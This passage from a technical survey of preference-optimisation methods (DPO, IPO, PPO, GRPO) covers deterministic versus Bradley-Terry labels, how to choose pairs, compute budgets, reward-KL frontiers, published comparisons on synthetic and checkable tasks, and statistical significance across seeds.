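A program can label a pair of responses in two ways. A deterministic label always marks the response with the higher reward as the winner. A noisy label is sampled from the Bradley-Terry model, so when the rewards differ by 1, the better response wins with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.731$, and more than a quarter of labels favour the worse one. DPO's theory assumes noisy labels of this kind, which is a reason to use them even when the right answer is known.

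Let $q$ be the share of comparisons in which one response beats another, and let $h$ be, as before, the amount by which training shifts the log-odds towards that response. With unlimited labels for the pair, each loss has its minimum at a different shift:

$$h_{\text{DPO}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}, \qquad h_{\text{IPO}} = \frac{2q-1}{2\tau}$$

With Bradley-Terry labels, $q = 0.731$ for C against either wrong answer. The log-odds of $q$ are exactly 1, so DPO raises the policy's log-odds of C against A by $1/0.5 = 2$ nats. This multiplies the odds by $e^2$, as the closed-form policy does, and C ends with probability 0.280.

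With deterministic labels, $q = 1$ and the log-odds are infinite, so DPO drives C towards probability 1 whatever the value of $\beta$. IPO's shift depends on $2q - 1$, which cannot exceed 1, so with $\tau = 0.5$ it stops at $h = 1$ and C ends at 0.125. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues explain that DPO in effect maximises an unbounded function of the preference probability, so raising that probability by the last fraction of a percent still increases the objective a lot, whereas IPO maximises the probability itself.

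The table gives all four combinations for the three-answer example, with $\beta = \tau = 0.5$, unlimited data and exact optimisation. The probability of C is also the average reward.

| Method | Labels | Probability of C | KL (nats) | Reward − 0.5 × KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |
| DPO | Bradley-Terry | 0.280 | 0.283 | 0.139 |
| DPO | Deterministic | → 1 | → 2.996 | → −0.498 |
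| IPO | Bradley-Terry | 0.077 | 0.007 | 0.074 |
| IPO | Deterministic | 0.125 | 0.043 | 0.104 |

DPO with deterministic labels easily earns the highest reward, but it scores worst on the KL-regularised objective it was meant to optimise, below even the untrained model. Which measure matters depends on the purpose of the experiment. If the checker captures everything one wants, a policy that always answers C is excellent, and its only fault is that it ignores the KL penalty set by $\beta$. If the checker stands in for a reward that people would only partly endorse, the KL term is useful because it limits how far the policy moves from the reference model to pursue that reward.

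IPO's low scores are not evidence against it either. With deterministic labels, halving $\tau$ to 0.25 gives $h = 2$ and exactly the best policy. Setting $\tau$ and $\beta$ to the same number regularises the two methods by different amounts, so comparing them at a single shared value is close to meaningless.

Real training differs from this calculation in ways that mostly make the two kinds of label more alike. In a large response space, most pairs occur only once, so their observed $q$ is 0 or 1 even when the labels are noisy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that a true preference of 80% can easily look like 100% in a small sample, and DPO will then treat it as certain. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing a deterministic preference with a single recorded label, which is a poor estimate of $q$. Sharing parameters across prompts also helps keep a real policy from reaching the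 extreme.

PPO's learned reward model gives it some protection that DPO lacks. According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, the reward model usually underfits deterministic labels, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty still constrains the policy. Comparing PPO with DPO on program-labelled pairs therefore also tests how well each method works when labels break the Bradley-Terry assumption.

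Because $q$ is known in a testbed, the program can include each pair in both orders and weight the two losses by $q$ and $1-q$, which is rarely possible with human data. This removes the sampling noise in the labels and keeps the optimum finite. It also gives the method more information than a human rater's single choice would, so the results are weaker evidence about training on human data.

The scale of the reward matters for noisy labels as well. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested reward learning on both noisy and deterministic synthetic preferences, and notes that scaling up the reward makes the noisy labels approach the deterministic ones. With a reward of 5 for a correct answer, C beats A in 99.3% of comparisons instead of 73.1%. Keeping $\beta$ at 0.5 would then push the policy much further, but raising it to 2.5 restores the shift of 2 nats and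 the same best policy, with far fewer wrong labels.

For the same reason, a value of $\beta$ tuned on one kind of label should not carry over to another. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) found that the best $\beta$ for DPO depends strongly on how reliable the comparisons are. Unreliable labels required very strong regularisation, which prevented the large updates the model needed.

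### Which pairs to label

With Bradley-Terry labels and unlimited data, the choice of pairs hardly matters as long as they link all the responses, because every pair is then consistent with the same best policy. With limited data, the choice affects how close training gets to that policy, and with deterministic labels it can change the target itself. Suppose three responses have rewards 0, 1 and 2. IPO's objective sets the same target gap for every pair, which is impossible to meet because the gap between the top and bottom responses must equal the sum of the other two. The policy it learns therefore depends on how often each pair occurs.

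Researchers have studied the quality of the responses most. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on different pairings of them. On UltraFeedback prompts, when the worst response was the loser, changing the winner from second-worst to best raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best response was the winner, changing the loser from second-best to worst raised the win rate only from 33.6% to 36.5%. They conclude that the quality of the winner matters most and that the gap between the two responses matters much less.

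That conclusion has less support on GSM8K, where answers can be checked. The same two changes raised accuracy there by 1.1 and 1.4 points, so the asymmetry disappears. As the winner's quality increased, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 78.6% before rising to 80.4%, although Pan and colleagues say it rose steadily on every benchmark. The effects may be small because these models were not trained specifically on mathematics. If a checker returns only 0 or 1, all correct responses tie, so the advice to pick the best winner means picking a correct one.

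Coverage is a more pressing concern on hard tasks. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the DPO loss carries no direct signal about a response that appears in no pair. If no sample contains answer C, comparing A with B cannot teach the policy that C is right. Real models can partly overcome this limit because their responses share parameters. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the probability of a response similar in meaning to the winner also rose noticeably. They recommend better sampling distributions and repeated rounds of sampling and training, which bring good responses into the pairs as the policy improves.

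Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, take up the case where responses are cheap and labels are expensive. They generate a large pool of responses and choose the pairs to label by minimising

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(I(\theta^*)\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}(\theta^*)\big)$$

Here $\theta^*$ denotes the parameters of the best policy. The matrix $\Sigma_D$ measures how much the selected pairs reveal about each direction in parameter space, and $\dagger$ denotes its pseudo-inverse. The matrix $I$ measures how much a move in each direction would alter the policy's output. The full expression is low when the labels reduce uncertainty about the directions that most alter that output. Under their assumptions, the shortfall from the best achievable objective has upper and lower bounds proportional to this expression divided by the number of labels. Because $\theta^*$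 is unknown before training, in practice they substitute the reference policy's parameters, which works if the two are close.

In the synthetic experiments, where Bradley-Terry labels and a known reward made the shortfall measurable, this substitute did nearly as well as a design that used $\theta^*$. Choosing pairs uniformly required more labels. Choosing responses in proportion to their reference probability did badly and barely improved with more data.

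That last result is also a concern for anyone who builds pairs by drawing two responses from the starting model, because the two procedures are nearly the same. In the three-answer example, the two responses are identical 55.5% of the time and are A and B 35% of the time. Only 9.5% of pairs compare C with a wrong answer. A study with no limit on checker calls can avoid this waste by scoring a larger pool of responses before choosing pairs, but a study meant to imitate scarce human labels cannot.

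Han and colleagues also tested their method with a language model on film reviews, using only 175 labelled pairs. It improved the trade-off between reward and KL, but the rival selection rules were simple, such as taking the first 175 pairs. Researchers comparing loss functions don't need this design; they can use one selection rule for every method and check whether the ranking stays the same under a second rule.

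### Fixing the budgets

Giving two methods "the same data" can mean giving them equal numbers of pairs or equal numbers of scored responses. These conditions are very different when one method uses all pairs and the other uses a single pair per prompt. Choosing the best and worst of 16 responses takes 16 checker calls and produces one pair. Rafailov and colleagues' film-review experiment used all six pairs from four responses to each of 25,000 prompts, so 100,000 scored responses produced 150,000 pairs.

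A comparison should fix, or at least report, the number of labels or checker calls, the number of sampled responses, the computing time, and the effort spent on tuning. The sample count should include responses discarded because their scores tied. GRPO has to generate a whole group before a tie can be detected and the group found useless, so an offline method's count should also include the responses sampled for prompts it filtered out. No single rule is fair to both offline and on-policy methods, because generating responses accounts for most of the computation in on-policy training but happens only once for offline methods. Comparing methods both at equal numbers of scored responses and at equal computing time is more informative than doing either alone.

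Every comparison should include the untrained reference policy and a model trained by supervised fine-tuning only on the winners. Both controls take little extra compute, and the second can be nearly as strong as DPO. Pan and colleagues kept the winners fixed and sampled the losers from the current policy during DPO training. After training on UltraFeedback, this reached a 37.6% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8% for supervised fine-tuning on the same winners. On GSM8K, the two scored 79.7% and 79.5%. If a method beats DPO but not the fine-tuned control, the result doesn't show that the method learns anything from comparisons.

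### Plotting reward against KL

A single score per method would mostly reflect how far each method moved from the reference policy, as the table for the three-answer example shows. The standard remedy is to train each method at several regularisation strengths and plot gold reward against KL divergence for every resulting policy. The upper edge of a method's points is its frontier, the most reward it obtained at each KL. All the trained policies in the three-answer table lie on one curve. With perfect optimisation, DPO and IPO have the same frontier on that task, and the labels determine only where each method stops along it.

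To estimate the KL divergence, one samples responses to held-out prompts from the trained policy and sums $\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the tokens of each response. Averaging per token would hide the divergence that accumulates over long responses. Summing the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position gives a lower-variance estimate.

The early template for this plot is Rafailov and colleagues' experiment on film reviews. The policy was GPT-2-large, a small language model from 2019, after supervised fine-tuning on reviews. Each prompt was the first two to eight tokens of a review. The team used a larger policy and classifier than its defaults because it found that the default policy wrote poor text and the default classifier gave somewhat inaccurate rewards. The classifier labelled the pairs deterministically, so the paper that introduced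 DPO tested it on labels that violate the assumption behind DPO's derivation.

They ran DPO with $\beta$ set to 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and PPO with target KL values of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats. Other runs trained the model to imitate the winners, or used a cruder loss that raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's. After every 100 training steps, they measured average reward and KL on test prompts. Including these intermediate policies gives the plot many more points than runs. It also reduces the effect of deterministic labels, since early checkpoints have not yet drifted far from the starting model.

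DPO's frontier lay above PPO's even when PPO received the classifier's scores directly instead of those of a learned reward model. This is a stronger result than a win over ordinary PPO. No policy can earn more reward than $\pi^*$ at the same KL, and PPO with the true reward was aiming at that policy, so its shortfall must come from optimisation, whether the algorithm, its settings or the length of training. The team tried both an off-the-shelf PPO implementation and one with normalised rewards and further tuning. The experiment shows that DPO was easier to optimise in that setting, but leaves open how much PPO would have improved with more tuning or training.

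Later papers reused the task with different conventions. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) plotted only converged policies, at six values of $\beta$ from 0.025 to 1, and averaged over ten generations. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) used fourteen values from 0.1 to 5. Its loss requires a margin between the preferred and rejected responses that depends on the difference between their rewards, whereas DPO uses only which reward is higher. Any improvement over DPO therefore combines the effects of a new loss and extra information from the classifier, and a fair comparison would need a baseline that also uses the reward differences.

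A researcher can compare two methods' frontiers only where they overlap. If one method's runs all fall between 1 and 3 nats and the other's between 5 and 10, the researcher needs to try more values of $\beta$ before ranking the methods.

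## What tasks with known rewards have shown about the methods

DPO beat PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' film-review experiment, but they tested only one task and one small model. In 2024 several teams used tasks with known rewards to test when one kind of method beats another. They mostly agreed that freshly sampled responses help, but PPO beat DPO in some experiments and lost to it in others.

### When the best responses are unlikely

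Tajwar and colleagues began with a small, fully controlled task. Each prompt is one token and each response is ten, drawn from a vocabulary of 100. Each token has its own reward, and a response's reward is the average over its tokens. They used two reward functions, one that is highest for tokens the reference policy seldom produces and one that is highest for tokens it often produces. They trained on the true reward, so errors in a reward model could not affect the result.

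The first experiment varied how old the training samples were. The policy sampled responses, learned to imitate the best ones and sampled again. For the same total number of samples, small batches drawn often from the latest policy worked better than large batches drawn rarely. Stale samples hurt performance much more when the best tokens were unlikely under the initial policy.

A rough calculation shows why. If the best token has a 1% chance at each of the ten positions, about one response in 9,000 contains exactly three of them. If training raises that chance to 10%, the figure is one in 17. A policy that keeps sampling as it trains therefore soon generates good combinations that a fixed dataset would rarely contain. If the best tokens are common from the start, the fixed dataset already contains many of these combinations.

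The study also compared losses on fixed data. Some losses only raise the probability of good responses, while others, including DPO and IPO, also lower the probability of bad ones. IPO beat plain imitation of the best sample, but imitation roughly matched IPO once it had an added term that lowered the probability of bad responses. The benefit was smaller when the reward favoured tokens that were already likely. Under that reward, in a simpler version with one-token responses, imitation beat IPO, so lowering the probability of bad responses does not always help.

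### The length tasks

Tajwar and colleagues then moved to language models, with rewards based on length. In Min Length, the shorter response is preferred, so the ideal response is empty. In Mode Length, the preferred response is the one closer to 203, the average length in the dataset. Skew Length keeps the Min Length reward but cuts 95% of the responses in the data to short random lengths, so that they differ from what the policy produces. The team trained PPO against a reward model learned from the preference pairs and tracked the true length throughout.

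| Task | Best responses under the reference policy | Effect of fresher samples on PPO | Offline DPO against fine-tuning on winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | Unlikely | Faster and better | DPO much better |
| Skew Length | Unlikely, with pairs unlike the policy's own responses | Faster and better | DPO much better |
| Mode Length | Likely | Little difference | About equal |

The experiments varied how fresh the training responses were by sampling between 64 and 256 at a time and using 64 for each update. With 256, the last of the four updates used responses from a policy three updates old.

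When the shorter response always wins, DPO can shorten responses further than fine-tuning on winners can. If response lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 400, the shorter of two responses averages 133, so a model that imitates the winners perfectly also averages 133. DPO learns from the contrast between winner and loser, which always favours shorter responses, and it can keep shortening them beyond anything in the data. In Mode Length, the winners already cluster around the target, so imitating them is enough.

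Training on fresh samples and lowering the probability of rejected responses also worked well together. Tajwar and colleagues ran DPO on pairs sampled from the current policy and ranked by the reward model. This beat both offline DPO and PPO on Min Length and Skew Length, and all the methods performed about the same on Mode Length. The researchers add that DPO on fresh samples will not always beat PPO.

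They explain these results with the two directions of the KL divergence between the policy $\pi$ and the best policy $\pi^*$:

$$\mathrm{KL}[\pi^* \,\|\, \pi] \quad \text{(forward)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*] \quad \text{(reverse)}$$

The forward divergence is large if $\pi$ gives too little probability to any response that $\pi^*$ favours, so minimising it spreads probability over all the good responses. The reverse divergence is large if $\pi$ produces responses that are unlikely under $\pi^*$, and a policy can keep it fairly low by concentrating on a few good responses. Imitating good responses from a fixed dataset minimises a forward divergence, whereas on-policy reinforcement learning minimises a reverse one, which moves probability faster. The proof is weaker for offline losses that also lower the probability of dispreferred responses. It shows that for any model there is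 some dataset on which the extra term helps, but not that it helps on the datasets people use.

The length tasks give only limited support to the general rule. Min Length and Skew Length share a reward, so comparing them isolates the effect of the data. Min Length and Mode Length differ both in where the best responses lie and in how much the policy has to learn. In Mode Length the starting policy is already close to the target, so the methods are almost certain to tie. A harder task whose best responses were also likely under the starting policy might still show a difference between them.

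A preference for shorter responses is also unusually easy for a reward model to generalise. "Shorter is better" holds at every length, so a reward model fitted to long responses still ranks short ones correctly. This favours methods that sample new responses and rely on the reward model's scores. Gao and colleagues' experiments, where the gold reward fell as the proxy reward kept rising, show what can happen when a reward model is less reliable outside its training data.

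Tajwar and colleagues therefore repeated some tests on AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following benchmark with a reward model that stands in for human raters. Fresher samples again gave a higher gold reward, with two other on-policy methods. DPO also beat fine-tuning on winners, both there and on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaFarm, DPO lowered the probability of both winners and losers, so responses outside the dataset must have become more probable. On UltraFeedback, the winners' probability rose, which they attribute to a larger model and to pairs whose two responses differed more.

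### PPO and DPO on the D2PO tasks

Singhal and colleagues compared three methods on their four tasks, each starting from 50,000 preference pairs. Offline DPO trained directly on the pairs. The other two methods used the pairs to fit a reward model and then sampled new responses throughout training. One was ordinary PPO, and the other used the reward model to pick the better of two new responses, then applied the DPO loss. The table gives the final gold reward, and higher is better in every column.

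| Method | Unique Nouns | Word Collector | Contrastive Distillation | Math Expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 12 | 6.9 | 0.08 | −17.1 |
| PPO | 24.9 | 6.7 | −0.20 | −13.2 |
| DPO on fresh samples | 33.2 | 7.8 | 0.22 | −3.5 |

DPO on fresh samples performed best in every comparison. On Math Expressions, where the reward counts the edits needed to correct a worked solution, it reduced the average number of edits from 17.1 to 3.5.

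The ranking of PPO and offline DPO depends on the task. PPO scored twice as high as offline DPO on Unique Nouns and also led on Math Expressions. Offline DPO scored higher on Contrastive Distillation and Word Collector, though its lead on Word Collector was too small to mean much. A study with only one of these tasks could have reported either ranking, depending on which one it used. The table doesn't give the spread between runs, so it is hard to tell how many of the smaller gaps are real.

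PPO and DPO on fresh samples used the same kind of reward model, so the gap between them comes from the loss, the settings or both. The gap between the two versions of DPO is harder to interpret. In the team's smaller experiments, DPO on fresh samples trained on 64,000 extra pairs labelled by the reward model, and offline DPO had none. The origin of the fixed pairs is also unclear. The paper describes them as outputs of the initial policy, but also says that the pairs for Unique Nouns and Word Collector came from UltraFeedback, which contains responses from other models. If those pairs did come from UltraFeedback, offline DPO trained on text that its 125-million-parameter policy would rarely produce.

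The reward model also became less accurate as training went on. Singhal and colleagues checked its choices against the true reward and found that on some tasks its accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than chance. By then the policy was generating responses unlike any in the original 50,000 pairs.

DPO reached 16.2 on Word Collector with 1,600 initial labels and 4,000 new labels from the true reward, collected on the policy's own responses during training. This is more than double the best result from 50,000 labels collected in advance. It is good evidence that labels on current responses help more than labels on old ones, at least on a task that is hard for a reward model to learn.

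In the same experiment, the score depended heavily on how many times the model was updated on each batch of labels. Four updates gave the 16.2, while one gave 12.1, eight gave 12.3 and sixteen gave 2.1. Changing this setting moved the score more than changing the method did in the 50,000-pair comparison on the same task.

### Responses that no pair covers

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) examines what DPO does with responses that appear in no preference pair. Its simplest example has three responses. The reference policy gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third. The only preference pair ranks the first response above the second. Any policy that gives the second response zero probability minimises the DPO loss, including one that produces the third response 90% of the time. PPO cannot learn such a policy, because giving the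 third response any probability would make the KL penalty infinite.

They also trained small neural networks on a task with eight prompts and eight responses, where each prompt has one best response and the preference pairs cover only some prompt-response combinations. In one highlighted case, DPO raised the probability of an uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also misjudged uncovered responses, but PPO still learned the best policy because it applies the KL penalty to the responses it samples, which kept the probability of uncovered ones low.

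This experiment shows that the problem can occur in training as well as in theory. It gives little evidence of how often the problem occurs, because Xu and colleagues deliberately left gaps in the data and the networks had few ways to generalise across them.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, objected that the three-response example relies on deterministic preferences, which imply an infinite reward gap. They showed that DPO can fail even with finite rewards and a small learning error. Suppose the reward implied by the policy is too low by 0.01 for both responses that the reference policy covers. With $\beta = 0.1$, each one's probability is then too low by a factor of $e^{-0.01/0.1} \approx 0.905$, and the missing 9.5% of the probability goes to the third response.

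Their general argument is about coverage, meaning how well the reference policy's responses represent those of another policy $\pi$. They measure it by the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities:

$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

DPO's guarantee requires this bound to hold for every possible policy, while the guarantee for RLHF with a reward model requires it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. Both guarantees limit the shortfall from the best policy to at most a constant times $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's responses. RLHF's $C$ is never larger than DPO's and can be far smaller.

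The weaker requirement is enough for RLHF because the KL divergence of its optimal policy from the reference policy is bounded. If the reward model's scores always lie between $-R$ and $R$, moving away from the reference policy can gain at most $2R$ in reward, so the optimal policy's KL penalty is at most $2R$ and its divergence is at most $2R/\beta$. This bound is loose, since $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ allow a divergence of 20 nats. Song and colleagues acknowledge that without a limit on the scores, the same counterexample would apply to RLHF.

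These worst-case results show that the DPO loss permits a bad policy, but training that starts from the reference policy may never reach it. A language model gives every possible response a nonzero probability, so the ratio is finite, though it can be very large.

Moving probability to unseen responses can even be right. Song and colleagues give an example in which three responses have the features $(1, 0)$, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the policy's log-probabilities are a weighted sum of these features plus a constant. Each response starts with probability one third. If the only training pair has the second response as the winner and the third as the loser, DPO raises the weight on the first feature and lowers the weight on the second. Changing each weight by 1 gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The winner becomes less likely, and only the unseen first response becomes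 more likely.

Whether that is good depends on the true reward. If the reward rises steadily with the first feature, DPO has found the best response without ever seeing it, but if the second response was the best, DPO has overshot. Min Length is a task where the reward rises steadily, which may partly explain why offline DPO did so well on it compared with imitation.

Song and colleagues also tested the argument on language models. Their method, HyPO, uses the ordinary DPO loss on fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh responses. Those responses need no labels, so any gain must come from better regularisation rather than new information about preferences. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats, averaged over three runs. It still fell short of published PPO results, so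 weak regularisation seems to be only part of DPO's problem.

### Tests on code and mathematics

Xu and colleagues then tested the methods on programming problems, where unit tests supply the reward. Within five attempts, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems in the APPS dataset after supervised fine-tuning, 44.4% after PPO, and 34.2% after a version of DPO trained on the model's own samples. On CodeContests, a harder dataset, PPO scored 22.4%, fine-tuning 15.2%, and offline DPO, which produced meaningless snippets, 0%.

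The PPO result depended heavily on how PPO was implemented. With a batch size of 64 and no further improvements, PPO scored 18.0% on the APPS problems, far below the DPO variant it later beat. Rescaling the training signal raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and a reference policy that slowly follows the trained one to 44.4%. The paper's ablation on code covers only PPO, so DPO may have had room to improve as well. Singhal and colleagues also used a batch size of 64. They chose it after tuning, on much smaller models, but it could still partly explain PPO's poor results in their table.

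The data also put DPO at a disadvantage. On APPS, when none of the model's five samples passed the tests, a solution from the dataset served as the preferred program. On CodeContests, all of offline DPO's pairs came from the dataset. In these cases DPO was learning from programs that its policy might never have written. The results therefore reflect both a weakness of the loss and a mismatch between the data and the policy.

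In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the two more cleanly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with a checker as the reward, and varied how often DPO switched to sampling from the latest policy. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two test sets.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath |
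|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 |
| DPO, sampling model updated every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 |
| DPO, sampling model updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 |
| DPO, sampling model updated every step | 58.7 | 39.6 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 |

Fresh samples added about five points on Math500, which confirms the main finding of 2024. With current data, changing the loss from DPO to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, made no clear difference. This revises another 2024 finding, in which DPO had looked unsuited to hard problems with checkable answers. Updating the sampling model every 100 steps was enough, so a team can generate many responses in parallel.

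The pattern was similar on chat prompts, where a reward model scored responses in training and a language model judged them in testing. With GPT-4o as the judge, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 39.4% for offline DPO, 62.8% for fully on-policy DPO and 59.1% for GRPO. Updating every 100 steps was too unstable on chat prompts, so the team used intervals of 5 and 10 steps. All of these results come from one starting model.

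### Explaining the advantage of fresh samples

In the mathematics experiment, every fresh sample came with a new and correct label, so on-policy training had more information to learn from. That cannot explain the results of the length tasks or the 50,000-pair comparison, where a reward model trained on the fixed pairs supplied the labels. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) stress how odd these results are in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They prove that if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards, and optimisation is exact, training through a reward model reaches the same policy as training on the pairs directly.

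Yet on-policy training kept its advantage on a summarisation task when they used the DPO loss, the same pairs and the same hyperparameters for both approaches. Extra passes over the fixed pairs did not close the gap. The number of samples did not explain it either, since nearly tripling the prompts for on-policy training barely helped. Both approaches also had the same regulariser, which suggests that Song and colleagues' coverage argument is not the whole explanation.

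Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. If so, a reward model can learn the judging rule from fewer examples, and on-policy training only has to search among policies that are best under some simple rule. On-policy training should then lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing, which they tested in two ways. With two-word summaries, a round of on-policy training added at most about one point of win rate. They then replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, a known reward that measures a summary's overlap with one written by a person. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing the person's summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. On-policy training gave no improvement with this reward.

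Poor labels could also explain the ROUGE-L result. The reward model had to predict the overlap without seeing the human-written summary, so its labels may have been poor, and fresh samples with poor labels would help little under any theory. The Min Length result also fits the proposal badly. Writing an empty response is about as easy as recognising that it is short, but Tajwar and colleagues still found a clear benefit from fresh samples. More than one mechanism is probably involved.

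*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows theoretically that RLHF, offline DPO and on-policy DPO can each perform best, depending on whether the reward model or the policy is unable to represent the right answer. It also constructs a case with a sparse true reward in which RLHF needs significantly fewer samples than DPO. These results make it less surprising that PPO does better than DPO on some tasks and worse on others.

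*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) treats coverage as something that changes during training. If the first batch of labels is large enough, it moves the policy closer to the best one. Samples from the new policy then cover the best policy's responses better, so the next batch is more informative. On-policy DPO needs a number of labels proportional to $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ to get within an error of $\epsilon$, while any method limited to pairs from the starting policy needs a number proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ in the worst case. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, these factors are 4.6 and 10,000.

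The proof assumes a simple class of policies and Bradley-Terry labels drawn from the true preferences in every round. A program that computes the true reward can supply such labels, but the fixed reward model in standard PPO cannot.

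## Deciding whether a ranking of methods is real and whether it transfers

Many of the comparisons above depend on a gap of a few points between two averages. Two equally good methods can differ by that much by chance, so it helps to know how large chance gaps tend to be.

Suppose a policy answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent test questions correctly. The standard error of its score, meaning the typical size of the error due to chance, is

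$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

On GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, a policy with 50% accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, about 1.9 points, so the gap has to reach about 3.8 points to be significant at the 5% level. With 36 questions, the standard error of a single score is 8.3 points. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, mentions an evaluation on 36 samples whose ranking changed when the sample grew to 500.

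This arithmetic treats the test questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions, as Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. A task generator has such a pool, whereas the one for GSM8K is hypothetical.

### Comparing methods on the same questions

Two methods usually answer the same test questions, and a paired test takes advantage of this. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, give no information about which is better. If method A alone is right on a share $b$ of the questions and method B alone on a share $c$, the gap is $b - c$ and its standard error is

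$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose A scores 52% and B scores 50% on GSM8K, and only A is right on $b = 11\%$ of the questions while only B is right on $c = 9\%$. The standard error of the gap is then 1.2 points, instead of the 1.9 points we would get by treating the two scores as independent. The two-point gap is still not significant, but a gap of 2.5 points would be.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. With one answer per question, the paired standard error of the gap between two models was usually about as large as the standard error of a single model's score. Much of the noise that remains after pairing comes from sampling, because a model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Averaging several answers per question reduces this noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems,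 Wang estimates that a gap must be about 11 points to be significant without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging.

But ten answers to one question do not count as ten questions, so Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question and calculating the standard error from those averages. A similar problem arises when questions come in related groups. MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test, has 250 problems, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 versions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, when the correct figure was 1.62.

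Problems generated from the same template resemble each other. Zeng and colleagues' test set of 2,500 problems comes from 50 tasks. It measures performance on those tasks precisely, but as evidence about new tasks it is closer to a sample of 50 than of 2,500.

### Variation between training runs

A generator can supply 10,000 questions, which cuts the standard error of a single score to 0.5 points, but more questions do not remove the variation between training runs. The random seed affects the order of the data and the responses the policy samples, so two runs of the same method produce different policies.

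Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a method's true accuracy between seeds, $S$ the number of seeds per method, and $e$ the paired standard error due to the questions. The standard error of the gap between two methods is then roughly

$$\sqrt{e^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{S}}$$

If scores vary across training seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 2$ points, and the limited number of test questions adds a standard error of $e = 1.4$ points to the difference between two methods, then the total standard error of that difference is 3.2 points with one run per method. Increasing the test set from 1,319 questions to 10,000 lowers it only to 2.9. Training five seeds per method and testing them on the original 1,319 questions lowers it to 1.9.

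Researchers usually plan for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, which statisticians call 80% power. To detect a gap of $\delta$ at the 5% level, even with unlimited questions, each method needs about

$$S = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

seeds. If $\sigma$ is 2 points, that means 16 runs per method for a two-point gap and 63 for a one-point gap. Few studies can afford this. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between seeds, when fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model, exceeded the effect of every change to the data or recipe. Its largest effect, 6.3 points, would have needed about 11 seeds per condition, and an effect of 3.2 points about 40.

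These numbers do not carry over from one setting to another. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, the required number of seeds changed by more than a factor of two between two training settings. Estimates of $\sigma$ from a handful of runs are also imprecise. With three seeds, a 95% confidence interval for $\sigma$ extends from about half to six times the estimate. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests running a pilot of about ten seeds before choosing the final number.

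Using the same seeds for both methods can make the comparison more precise. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant called VEPO on three shared seeds. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each method's score varied by about half a point between seeds, but VEPO led by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. Three seeds is a small sample, but such consistent differences are more convincing than the two averages alone.

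With a single seed, one method can easily appear better than another by chance. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) tests another GRPO variant on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. With the main experiment's seed, the variant answered 8.6% of questions correctly on a single attempt, compared with 7.6% for GRPO. With the other two seeds, GRPO led by 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points. However, when a question counted as solved if any of 256 attempts was correct, the variant led with all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points. The results therefore support the claim that the variant widens the range of problems the policy can solve with many attempts, but not the claim that it improves accuracy on a single attempt.

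### Correcting for many comparisons

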